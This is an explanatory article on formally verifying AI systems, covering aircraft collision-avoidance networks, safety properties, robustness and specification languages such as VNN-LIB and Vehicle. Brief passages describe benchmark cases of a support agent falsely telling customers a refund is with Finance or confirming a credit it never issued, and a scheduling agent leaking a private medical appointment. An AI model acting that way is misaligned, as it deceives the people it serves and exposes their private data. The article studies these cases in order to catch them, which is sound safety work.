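# Formal verification and validation of AI systems, and how safety properties are specified

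## What it means to verify a learned system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Chip designers and software engineers have relied on it for decades. In a learned system, at least part of the behaviour comes from training on data, usually in a neural network, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Proofs about such systems are harder to get. They are also easier to misread, because a theorem about one part of the system can be mistaken for a theorem about the whole.

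ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance adviser for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for each encounter in advance and stored the results in a table. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of about 180, it exceeds 2 GB (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*), while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks take in the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and return one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

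The other system is a language-model agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It reads messages, looks up orders, calls a tool that moves money, and writes replies. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade such agents, gives the agent eight rules in plain English. For example, the agent must confirm eligibility before moving any money, refund exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised, and tell the customer only what its observations support.

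Some properties of the aircraft adviser can be proved. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that prototype networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Engineers can only measure how often aircraft come too close in realistic traffic by simulating many encounters, and they can only check whether the sensors are working on a particular flight by monitoring them during it. For the refund agent, an engineer could prove that a small program in front of the payment tool blocks every refund above the authorised amount. Estimating how often the agent misreads the policy requires a sample of conversations, and checking whether a particular reply is true requires a person or another system to read it.

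### The basic terms

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do and the assumptions under which those requirements apply. The aircraft adviser's specification is unusually complete because Christensen and colleagues use the original table, which gives one correct advisory for every entry.

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification and the system serve the actual need. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, phrases these as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Comparing the networks with the table is verification, while checking whether the table keeps aircraft apart is validation.

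A system can meet its specification and still behave unacceptably. In one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator instructs a support agent never to tell customers that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance, even though nobody has sent it there. An agent that obeys fully meets the operator's specification but deceives the customer, and the benchmark counts its reply as wrong.

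A trace is the recorded sequence of states or actions in one run, such as customer identified, order read, eligibility confirmed, money sent, reply sent. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. These definitions make it possible to distinguish safety properties from liveness properties precisely.

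A safety property is one whose every violation is already visible in some finite beginning of a trace. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

When a run breaks a safety property, it reaches a point after which nothing can repair the violation. For example, if the property is "no money moves before the agent confirms eligibility," a payment sent before confirmation breaks it, whatever the agent does later.

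A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, and no unfinished trace can refute it. For every finite beginning $\alpha$ there is some continuation that still satisfies the property:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Every customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, because the reply might still come however long the customer has waited. With a deadline, as in "every customer gets a reply within a day", it becomes a safety property, provided that the trace records the time, because a day without a reply is enough to show a violation.

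Safety and liveness properties require different proof methods. A safety proof uses an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement such as "no payment until the check passes, and the check does eventually pass" can always be split into one of each.

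A counterexample is a concrete input or trace that violates the property, such as a pair of starting positions from which the adviser steers two aircraft together. A verifier is a program that searches for proofs or counterexamples. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. One common design computes, for a whole range of inputs, a range of outputs that is certain to contain every output the system can produce from them. If everything in that output range is acceptable, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the unacceptable outputs may be ones the system never produces. A complete verifier settles every question in its class, given enough time. Running the adviser on every point of a finite grid is both sound and complete for questions about that grid.

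A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that checks every step of a formal proof, whether a person or a program wrote it. *TorchLean* (2026), for example, formalizes neural networks in Lean.

### What a learned component changes

Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the traditional verification task as $M \models P$, meaning that the model $M$ of a system satisfies the property $P$. For example, $M$ might be a program that uses locks and $P$ the absence of deadlock. The verifier often also needs $E$, a description of the environment in which $M$ runs. $M$, $P$ and $E$ are all harder to define when the system is learned.

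$M$ is hard to verify because its code reveals little about its behaviour. Each hidden layer of an adviser network multiplies the values from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero, so $V_i = \max(0,\, W_iV_{i-1} + B_i)$. The same few lines of code run any network of this type, so retraining can change when the aircraft turns without changing the program. People can't work out the behaviour by reading the weights either; Katz and colleagues call manual reasoning about large networks impossible. Automated reasoning is also hard. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden nodes that either pass their value on or output zero, so a naive proof by cases could require checking $2^{300}$ cases for a single network.

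The property $P$ often exists only as training data. Labelled examples give the right answer for finitely many inputs, and the system has to generalize to the rest. This is much less of a problem for the aircraft adviser, which has its table. A camera system that must recognise pedestrians has nothing comparable, and no one can formally define a pedestrian. The refund agent is an intermediate case. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) turns one clause of a retail policy, that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, into a condition that software checks before the refund tool runs. The rule about asserting only what the observations support cannot be translated as directly.

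Nobody can list all the inputs that the environment $E$ may supply. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible values, and customers can type anything. The exception is a system with few inputs and a coarse enough grid. Christensen and colleagues ran networks for two simplified, open-source versions of the adviser on every grid point. Their best designs reproduced at least 97% of the table, and a small correction table held the remaining entries, which made the combined system match the original table at every grid point. That guarantee doesn't cover the continuous space between grid points, and the combined system reproduces any mistake in the original table.

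### Four objects of verification

Verifying an AI system may mean verifying the network alone, the network in a loop with its environment, the actions of an agent, or software that an AI has written.

The theorems in *Reluplex* constrain the network's output on a single evaluation, for every input in a region, but do not model how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out why this does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Even if the network always commands a turn when an intruder is dead ahead, whether the aircraft miss each other still depends on how fast the turn takes effect and on what the network advises a second later.

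Bak and Tran analysed the loop under assumptions that favoured the adviser: perfect sensors, instant obedience, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. In one case the advised aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight, and the adviser turned it back into the intruder's path. They also proved safety for a narrower system, in which the advised aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and the networks' inputs were rounded to a grid. That proof does not cover the original networks without rounding, an intruder that manoeuvres, or a slow response to an advisory.

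For a language-model agent, it is usually most practical to verify the actions. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a refund on a Mastercard for an order paid with a gift card. The model proposes the call, a gate checks it against the order's payment history and blocks it, and the agent then explains the policy and resubmits with the gift card. A small proof about the gate's code would cover every call that passes through it, whatever text the model generated, but it would not cover what the agent tells the customer. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of its tools can issue one. An agent that confirms the credit anyway makes no forbidden call, so a check on tool calls would not detect the false confirmation.

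Software that an AI writes is in some ways the easiest of the four to verify, because it is ordinary code and the verifiers built for human programmers work on it. The *Singapore Consensus* lists proofs about AI-written code, and about the software that surrounds or contains a model, among its research directions. A proof that a refund routine never pays out more than the order total would hold whichever model wrote it, but would give no assurance about the next routine from the same model or about the model's conduct as an agent. Some skills are also harder to write as code than others. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that a physicist could typically program a rocket steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the image processing by which they recognise their mother.

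A real product may need results about several of these objects. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of robotics and formal methods specialists, describes one way to connect the results. Each component gets an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Engineers verify each contract with whatever technique fits. The workshop did not settle how to combine the separate results into one level of confidence, or even how to be sure that different techniques have verified the same property.

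### Testing, proof, estimation and monitoring

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How the system behaves on the inputs tried | Every other input |
| Proof | That the property holds in every case the assumptions allow | Cases outside the assumptions, and needs that nobody wrote down |
| Statistical estimation | A failure rate, with a margin of error, for a stated mix of situations | Which rare cases fail, and the rate in a different mix |
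| Monitoring | Whether the present run has broken the rule so far | Future runs, and anything the trace does not record |

Bak and Tran compared random simulation with the exhaustive method on the aircraft adviser. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters, drawn evenly from the full operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17 collisions each. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches had no collisions, and an engineer who ran only one batch would probably have seen none. The collisions that simulation found in the converging case all involved a slow aircraft, flying at no more than 343 feet per second, while the exhaustive method found one at 964 feet per second.

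Simulation can still be the better tool for estimating how often collisions occur. An earlier study of the same networks simulated encounters using models of how aircraft really fly, added sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in ten thousand. A regulator needs a number like that, and the proof attempt cannot supply it because a counterexample shows that a collision is possible but not how often to expect one. But a system can have a low average collision rate even if it causes a few collisions while preventing many, which is how Bak and Tran interpreted the case of the aircraft that turned back.

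Runtime monitoring checks only the behavior that occurs while the system runs, but it needs no model of the network and can detect faults in the real system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Runtime monitors caught faults that the researchers had injected, and trials on physical hardware exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

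### The obstacles of 2016 and the field in 2026

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry named five challenges for verifying AI in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Environment modelling is hard because a model of traffic that lets other drivers do anything will always contain a crash, while a stricter model may leave out the driver who causes one. Formal specification is hard because concepts such as "pedestrian" have no formal definition. System modelling requires a faithful description of a network with thousands or millions of parameters that is still small enough to analyse. Computational engines, the solvers that do the searching, have to handle networks of that size. The last challenge, correct-by-construction design, is to build a component to meet its specification instead of leaving all the proof work until after training.

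A year later, *Reluplex* improved the engines by verifying networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Progress since then has been uneven. Newcomb and Ochoa's February 2026 review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, found 46 empirical studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and sorted them into eight families of methods. The networks were small or medium-sized. Nearly all the studies applied formal methods only after training, and many tested their methods only on small, specialised benchmarks. The count of 46 means little, because the search covered four digital libraries and required particular phrases, and the review excluded proofs about code that a model had written. The limitations the studies share are more informative because they closely match the 2016 list, with scale and correct-by-construction design still among the main unsolved problems.

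Newcomb and Ochoa also identify large language models as a gap. The chatbot study they discuss relies on a component that converts each user message into structured data, which a general language model may not have. The *Singapore Consensus* had similarly concluded in 2025 that existing techniques cannot give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* and *LedgerAgent*, which both appeared after the review's search had closed, check an agent's tool calls from outside, without requiring a theorem about the network that proposes the calls.

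## Turning a safety requirement into a checkable property

"Avoid collisions" and "don't leak private information" are requirements that anyone can understand and no verifier can check. To make them checkable, an engineer has to decide which quantities reveal the harm and which values of those quantities are unacceptable. The steps are:

1. Name the hazard, meaning the situation that would hurt someone or cause a loss.
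2. Find the variables through which the hazard shows, and fix their units.
3. Set the operating conditions, meaning the ranges and assumptions within which the property must hold.
4. Write the relation between the variables that the system must never produce or must always maintain.
5. Record what the relation leaves out.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method common in aviation, to find the hazards. The engineer lists everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. The engineer then looks for behaviours that could cause each loss and decides which losses are serious enough to prevent.

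Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The user values privacy and the other meeting attendees value timely notice, so a leak and a late update both count as losses. In their scenario, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The resulting requirements are that notification emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and that the agent must promptly tell every other attendee about a change. Doshi and colleagues limit the method to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

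### The aircraft adviser, step by step

For the aircraft adviser, the hazard is a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran write it as $\rho < 500$ and $\tau = 0$, where $\rho$ is the horizontal distance in feet and $\tau$ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Five more variables complete the description of an encounter: the intruder's direction relative to the aircraft's own heading ($\theta$), the intruder's relative heading ($\psi$), the two speeds ($v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$) and the previous advisory. The adviser uses $\tau$ and the previous advisory to select one of its 45 networks, which takes the other five variables as inputs. The network outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the adviser selects the advisory with the lowest score.

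The choice of variables can cause problems. The angle $\theta$ jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ when the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. In one collision that Bak and Tran found, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right at that jump, a few seconds before the two aircraft collided. They consider the jump a likely cause.

The operating conditions come from the ranges on which the designers trained the networks: distances up to 60,760 feet, speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder, and all angles. In another of the collisions, a fast intruder approached from beyond the maximum distance. The adviser ordered a turn as soon as it could, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest increasing the maximum distance so that the turn can start earlier.

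Katz and colleagues wrote ten relations for the networks. Property 1 is

$$\rho \ge 55947.691 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 1145 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{int}} \le 60 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}} \le 1500,$$

where $y_{\text{COC}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". In words, if the intruder is far away and much slower, that score stays at or below a fixed threshold. Katz and colleagues proved the property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

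Property 1 covers very little of the requirement "avoid collisions". Its conditions include about 8% of the distance range and 5% of each speed range, or roughly one five-thousandth of the input space. These encounters also involve little danger, because the property is meant to prevent unnecessary alerts. A network that reported "clear of conflict" in every situation, with a score of zero, would satisfy it.

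Property 3 rules out that network. It forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800 \;\wedge\; |\theta| \le 0.06 \;\wedge\; \psi \ge 3.10 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980 \;\wedge\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{COC}} \text{ is not the lowest score.}$$

Proving Property 3 prevents hardly any collisions, although the property looks much closer to the hazard. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so no advisory can keep the two 500 feet apart if they are at the same altitude. If they will stay vertically separated for more than a second, they pass safely whatever advisory the network gives. Property 3 is still a good test of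 whether the network has learned a sensible pattern.

Katz and colleagues did not check property 3 on three of the networks, which handle encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute. "Clear of conflict" can presumably be the right answer there. The adviser is still a standard benchmark in the field's annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those three, and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. A counterexample to property 3 from one of the three networks is a fair test of a verifier but poor evidence of a fault in the adviser.

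A failed check can also mean that the property was wrong. Property 2 requires that, under the same conditions as property 1, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. When property 8 failed, they judged the behaviour unacceptable and planned to retrain the network. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown.

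The property closest to "avoid collisions" is the one that Bak and Tran tried to prove about whole flights. Writing $\rho_n$ and $\tau_n$ for the values after $n$ seconds, it is

$$\rho_0 > 60760 \;\Rightarrow\; \forall n:\; \neg(\rho_n < 500 \wedge \tau_n = 0).$$

Even this formula has omissions that should be recorded, along with the ideal flying conditions that Bak and Tran assumed. It checks for collisions only once a second. It has no variable for a second intruder and does not cover an intruder that first appears inside the range, for example after taking off nearby.

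### The kinds of property in use

Property 1 is an example of an output range, which has the general form

$$a \le x \le b \;\Rightarrow\; c \le f(x) \le d.$$

Collins Aerospace contributed another case to the competition, a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical component has left. The estimate must fall within an expected range when the inputs are within given ranges. Engineers can write such a property only if they know which estimates are reasonable for those inputs.

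For images and text they usually don't know that, which is why the field relies so heavily on local robustness, as Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The CAISAR Platform*. Local robustness needs only an example $x$ and a distance $\delta$:

$$\forall x':\; \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

Distance here means the largest change in any single input. Katz and colleagues tested one adviser network at five arbitrary points. At one point, its advisory could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025, while at three others it stayed the same even within 0.1. An acceptable distance therefore has to be set separately for each point.

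Local robustness does not require the network's answer to be right. If a network misreads a stop sign, a proof of robustness shows that it misreads every similar image in the same way. The distance also can't be interpreted without its units. Alberti and colleagues point out that many systems rescale inputs before passing them to the network, and that the standard specification format does not record this step. If the rescaling multiplies every pixel value by four, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 at the network covers changes of only up to 0.0025 in the image.

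Monotonicity compares two runs of the network:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

Databases use neural networks to predict how many rows a query will return. A broader query can't return fewer rows than a narrower one, so its predicted count shouldn't be lower either. This property, monotonicity, is useful because it constrains the predictions even when no one knows the correct number.

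Fairness between similar inputs also compares two runs. Suppose that a shop's network gives each refund request a fraud score, and that $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the customer's nationality. The property is

$$x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree except on nationality} \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon.$$

A network that never receives the nationality satisfies this trivially, even if it penalises postcodes where most residents are immigrants. A stronger version limits how much the scores can differ between any two inputs that are close together. Katz and colleagues call this global robustness. They check it by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of nodes, and they proved it only for small networks.

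For a system that acts over time, the invariant is often a safe set of states $S$, which the system never leaves once it starts there. If the controller $\pi$ chooses an action in state $s$ and $F$ gives the next state, $S$ must satisfy

$$S \cap \text{Bad} = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad s \in S \;\Rightarrow\; F(s, \pi(s)) \in S.$$

The competition's cersyve benchmark checks these two conditions for control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the network that defines the set with the controller and the equations of motion, so that a standard verifier can handle all three together. The guarantee applies to the real system only as far as those equations describe it accurately.

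Properties of an agent's actions refer to its trace. Write $a_i$ for the $i$-th action. The refund agent's rule that no money moves before it confirms eligibility becomes

$$a_i = \text{refund}(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j < i:\; a_j = \text{confirm}(o),$$

where $o$ is the order. Including $o$ matters, because without it a confirmation for one order would license a refund on another.

Doshi and colleagues also turn "promptly notify" into an order of actions. Directly after each calendar update, the agent must send one email to every attendee. This replaces the vague "promptly" with a rule that a program can check, but an email that gives the wrong time would still satisfy the rule.

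The privacy requirement becomes a limit on where data may flow. Let $R(d)$ be the set of people allowed to see an item $d$. An email $m$ to a person $p$ must satisfy

$$p \in R(m), \quad\text{where}\quad R(m) \subseteq R(d) \text{ for every item } d \text{ that contributed to } m.$$

In the calendar example, $R(d)$ is the list of people attending the event, plus anyone the user explicitly approves. The rule keeps the medical appointment out of the email to colleagues without the software having to recognise that the appointment is medical. However, the rule uses attendance as a proxy for permission to know about the event, so it would let through a remark in a meeting's description that the user wanted to hide from one attendee.

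It is also hard to tell which items contributed to a message, since everything the agent has read may influence what it writes. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking all emails once the agent has listed the calendar. Combined with the rule that every update needs an email, this policy would prevent the agent from rescheduling a meeting after looking at the calendar, so properties that each seem reasonable still have to be checked against one another.

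### When the inputs are pixels or words

All these formulas need variables with a known meaning. The aircraft adviser receives a distance in feet, so an engineer can write $\rho < 500$. A car's camera supplies pixel values, and nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a pedestrian is present. A requirement that the car keep two metres from every pedestrian constrains positions precisely, but it doesn't define which images the camera network must recognise as containing a pedestrian. Researchers have tried three substitutes for such a formula.

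One substitute is a generative network, which turns a few meaningful numbers into an image. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator $G$ takes a distance $d$ and four numbers $z$ that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network $D$ estimates the distance from the image. For a small interval of half-width $r$ around a distance $d_0$, the property is

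$$|d - d_0| \le r \;\wedge\; z \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; |D(G(d,z)) - d_0| \le r + m,$$

where $m$ is a small margin. The verifier now has five inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels.

The distribution-shift benchmark uses the same idea for handwritten digits. Its generator has learned to shear a digit sideways, and the classifier must classify every slanted version correctly. In both benchmarks, a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator has not learned to produce images of vehicles at night, the proof does not cover night driving, and the formula does not show this omission.

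For text, the usual substitute is a region around a sentence embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model converts a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, developed the method behind safeNLP, another benchmark in the competition. It covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical queries that call for caution. For each example sentence, the researchers generate variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They embed all of them as points in 30 dimensions and draw the smallest box $H$ that contains the points. A small classifier $N$ must then satisfy

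$$\forall v \in H:\; N(v) = \text{positive}.$$

A proof is less useful when it covers a smaller box, because the box contains fewer new sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that, after suitable training, a verifier could prove the property for over 98% of very small cubes around single sentences, but for at most 6% of boxes around whole clusters of sentences. Boxes around the variants of one sentence were a workable compromise. With a more precise verifier, the best networks reached 46% on the question about machines and 83% on the medical queries.

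Even a well-sized box may contain the wrong sentences. In one example, a user who likes to chat to a human asks the chatbot whether it is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is a machine. If that sentence falls inside the box, a classifier that satisfies the property is guaranteed to misclassify it. People can't easily inspect a box for such errors, because most points in it correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. The property also covers only the classifier, so a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still answer that it is human.

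The third substitute is to let a vision-language model, which has learned to match images with captions, decide whether a concept is present. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, apply it to an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. They use the model CLIP to compare each camera image $I$ with a caption $c$, and define

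$$\text{present}(c, I) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \text{similarity}(I, c) > 0.4.$$

"On the path" and "cone encountered" then become true-or-false variables that a program can check over a sequence of images. This is the most flexible of the three substitutes, since anyone can write a new caption, but it has the least evidence to support it. Mavridou and colleagues illustrate it with one short sequence and give no error rate for the 0.4 threshold. They also note that these models still handle complex spatial relationships poorly. If CLIP misclassifies an orange bag as a cone, the rover satisfies the formula without reaching its goal.

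### True properties that miss the hazard

Suppose a verifier proves that a traffic-sign reader is robust to changes of up to 15 brightness levels in every pixel, the largest distance in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them differ from the original only by faint random noise that no camera would record. A streak of rain can change some pixels by a hundred levels, so the proof does not cover the rainy image, and the sign reader could still fail whenever it rains.

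Choosing a more realistic disturbance helps only if the range of disturbance verified is large enough to matter. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises objects when its camera moves, which is a real hazard for robots. Its designers used detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how camera movement affects each pixel. But the benchmark's movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, are far smaller than those of a camera on a robot driving across a floor.

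## Choosing a specification language

Software can check a formula such as property 3 for the aircraft adviser only if it is written in a language the software can parse. Which language to choose depends on whether the requirement concerns one evaluation of a network, a sequence of actions, a physical signal, a single request, or how often something happens. For example, a language for a network's inputs and outputs usually can't express the order of events, and a language for the order of an agent's actions can't describe the arithmetic inside a network.

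### Inputs and outputs of a network

VNN-LIB is the common language of neural network verifiers and the one the annual competition uses. A VNN-LIB file accompanies a network stored in ONNX, a standard file format for trained models. After an opening line with the version number, property 3 looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network adviser
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

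(assert (and (>= X[0] 1500.0) (<= X[0] 1800.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.06)  (<= X[1] 0.06)))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))
(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

The five inputs are $\rho$, $\theta$, $\psi$, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, and `Y[0]` is the score for "clear of conflict". The example omits the upper limits of the operating ranges.

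The last assertion is the opposite of what the engineer wants, because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. Here that is an encounter with the intruder close and dead ahead in which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. The verifier looks for an input that makes every assertion true at once:

$$\exists X:\; A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_k.$$

A verifier searches for an input that violates the property, so the specification file has to state the property's negation. The answer "satisfiable" means that the verifier found such an input and the property is false, while "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds. If an engineer forgets to negate the property, the verifier searches for an input on which the network behaves well, and finding one reveals almost nothing. Negation also changes the logical structure of a property. Local robustness, for instance,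 requires the correct class to beat every other class on all nearby inputs, so the file has to describe a nearby input on which at least one other class wins.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no declarations, only assertions about variables whose names began with X or Y. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes four faults in that version. The language had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It had no types, so a user could not state whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact or as the rounded numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact definition of the mathematical problem that a file poses, so no one could prove that a verifier solves the right problem.

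Because of the limit of one network, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into one large ONNX file to check properties such as monotonicity. The verifier then could not reuse its analysis of one copy for the other, and the file it checked was not the one the product would run.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, types and semantics, and a file can declare several networks. For a network that predicts the size of a database query's result from two inputs, a violation of monotonicity looks like this:

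```
(declare-network narrow
  (declare-input  A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network broad
  (equal-to narrow)
  (declare-input  C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The line `equal-to` marks both declarations as referring to the same model file, so the verifier can share its deductions between them. Another keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as an adviser before and after retraining. A specification file can also constrain values in a network's hidden layers.

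Both examples use the type `real` to accommodate the many verifiers that treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Deployed networks compute with rounded numbers, typically 32 bits long, and a property that holds for the exact network can fail for the rounded one. In version 2.0, declaring `real` explicitly allows the verifier to use exact arithmetic, even though the result may not hold for the deployed network. An author who wants a guarantee about the network as it runs declares `float32` instead.

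The semantics took more work because ONNX has no formal semantics and changes with every release. Roy and colleagues therefore listed the minimum that VNN-LIB needs from a model format, such as which number types exist and what function a model computes. They defined everything else relative to that list and formalized the standard in the proof assistant Agda. A proof about a VNN-LIB tool still depends on someone supplying a correct semantics for ONNX.

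The new grammar allows products of variables, and Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements. But Roy and colleagues say that the arithmetic operators are the same as in version 1.0, and a verifier may decline nonlinear files. The new version does add a standard command through which each verifier reports what it supports. Adoption has been quick. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a 2.0 version, although some verifiers fell back on the old version for constructs they didn't recognise.

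A file can't express some requirements. It supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can't contain a sine or a square root. The only quantifier is the implicit "there exists" at the front. The requirement "for every encounter there is some advisory that keeps the aircraft apart" therefore has no direct translation, because its negation needs a "there exists" followed by a "for all".

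### Specifications in the engineer's own terms

When a system rescales its inputs, the VNN-LIB file has to contain the rescaled numbers, so an expert on the road or the aircraft can no longer interpret them. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use "embedding gap" to mean the difficulty of connecting proofs about these numbers with proofs about the surrounding system. Casadio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the mismatch between boxes and sentences.

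Vehicle, their language, lets an engineer write the property in ordinary units and include the rescaling in it. In their example, a car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line and returns a change in sideways velocity. Slightly shortened, the specification is:

```
@network
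controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

nearRoad x = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and
             -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25

@property
steersBack = forall x . nearRoad x =>
  -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
          + 2 * x ! 0 - x ! 1 < 1.25
```

The numbers follow from the requirement that the car never leave the road. Call the current reading $x$ and the previous one $y$. If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, its next position is about $x + (x - y) = 2x - y$, and the network's output $v$ shifts that to $v + 2x - y$. The property requires this sum to be within 1.25 metres of the centre. The wind can shift by up to 1 per step. Each reading can be off by 0.25, which adds at most 0.75 because the sum uses $x$ twice and $y$ once. The car is therefore at most $1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3$ metres from the centre, which is the edge of the road.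 The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies to every later step.

Vehicle translates the property into two queries for the verifier Marabou, one for each side on which the sum could exceed its limit. It rescales the bounds of $-3.25$ and $3.25$ metres to 0.09375 and 0.90625 in these queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a loss function for training, which penalises the network for violating the property but doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies it.

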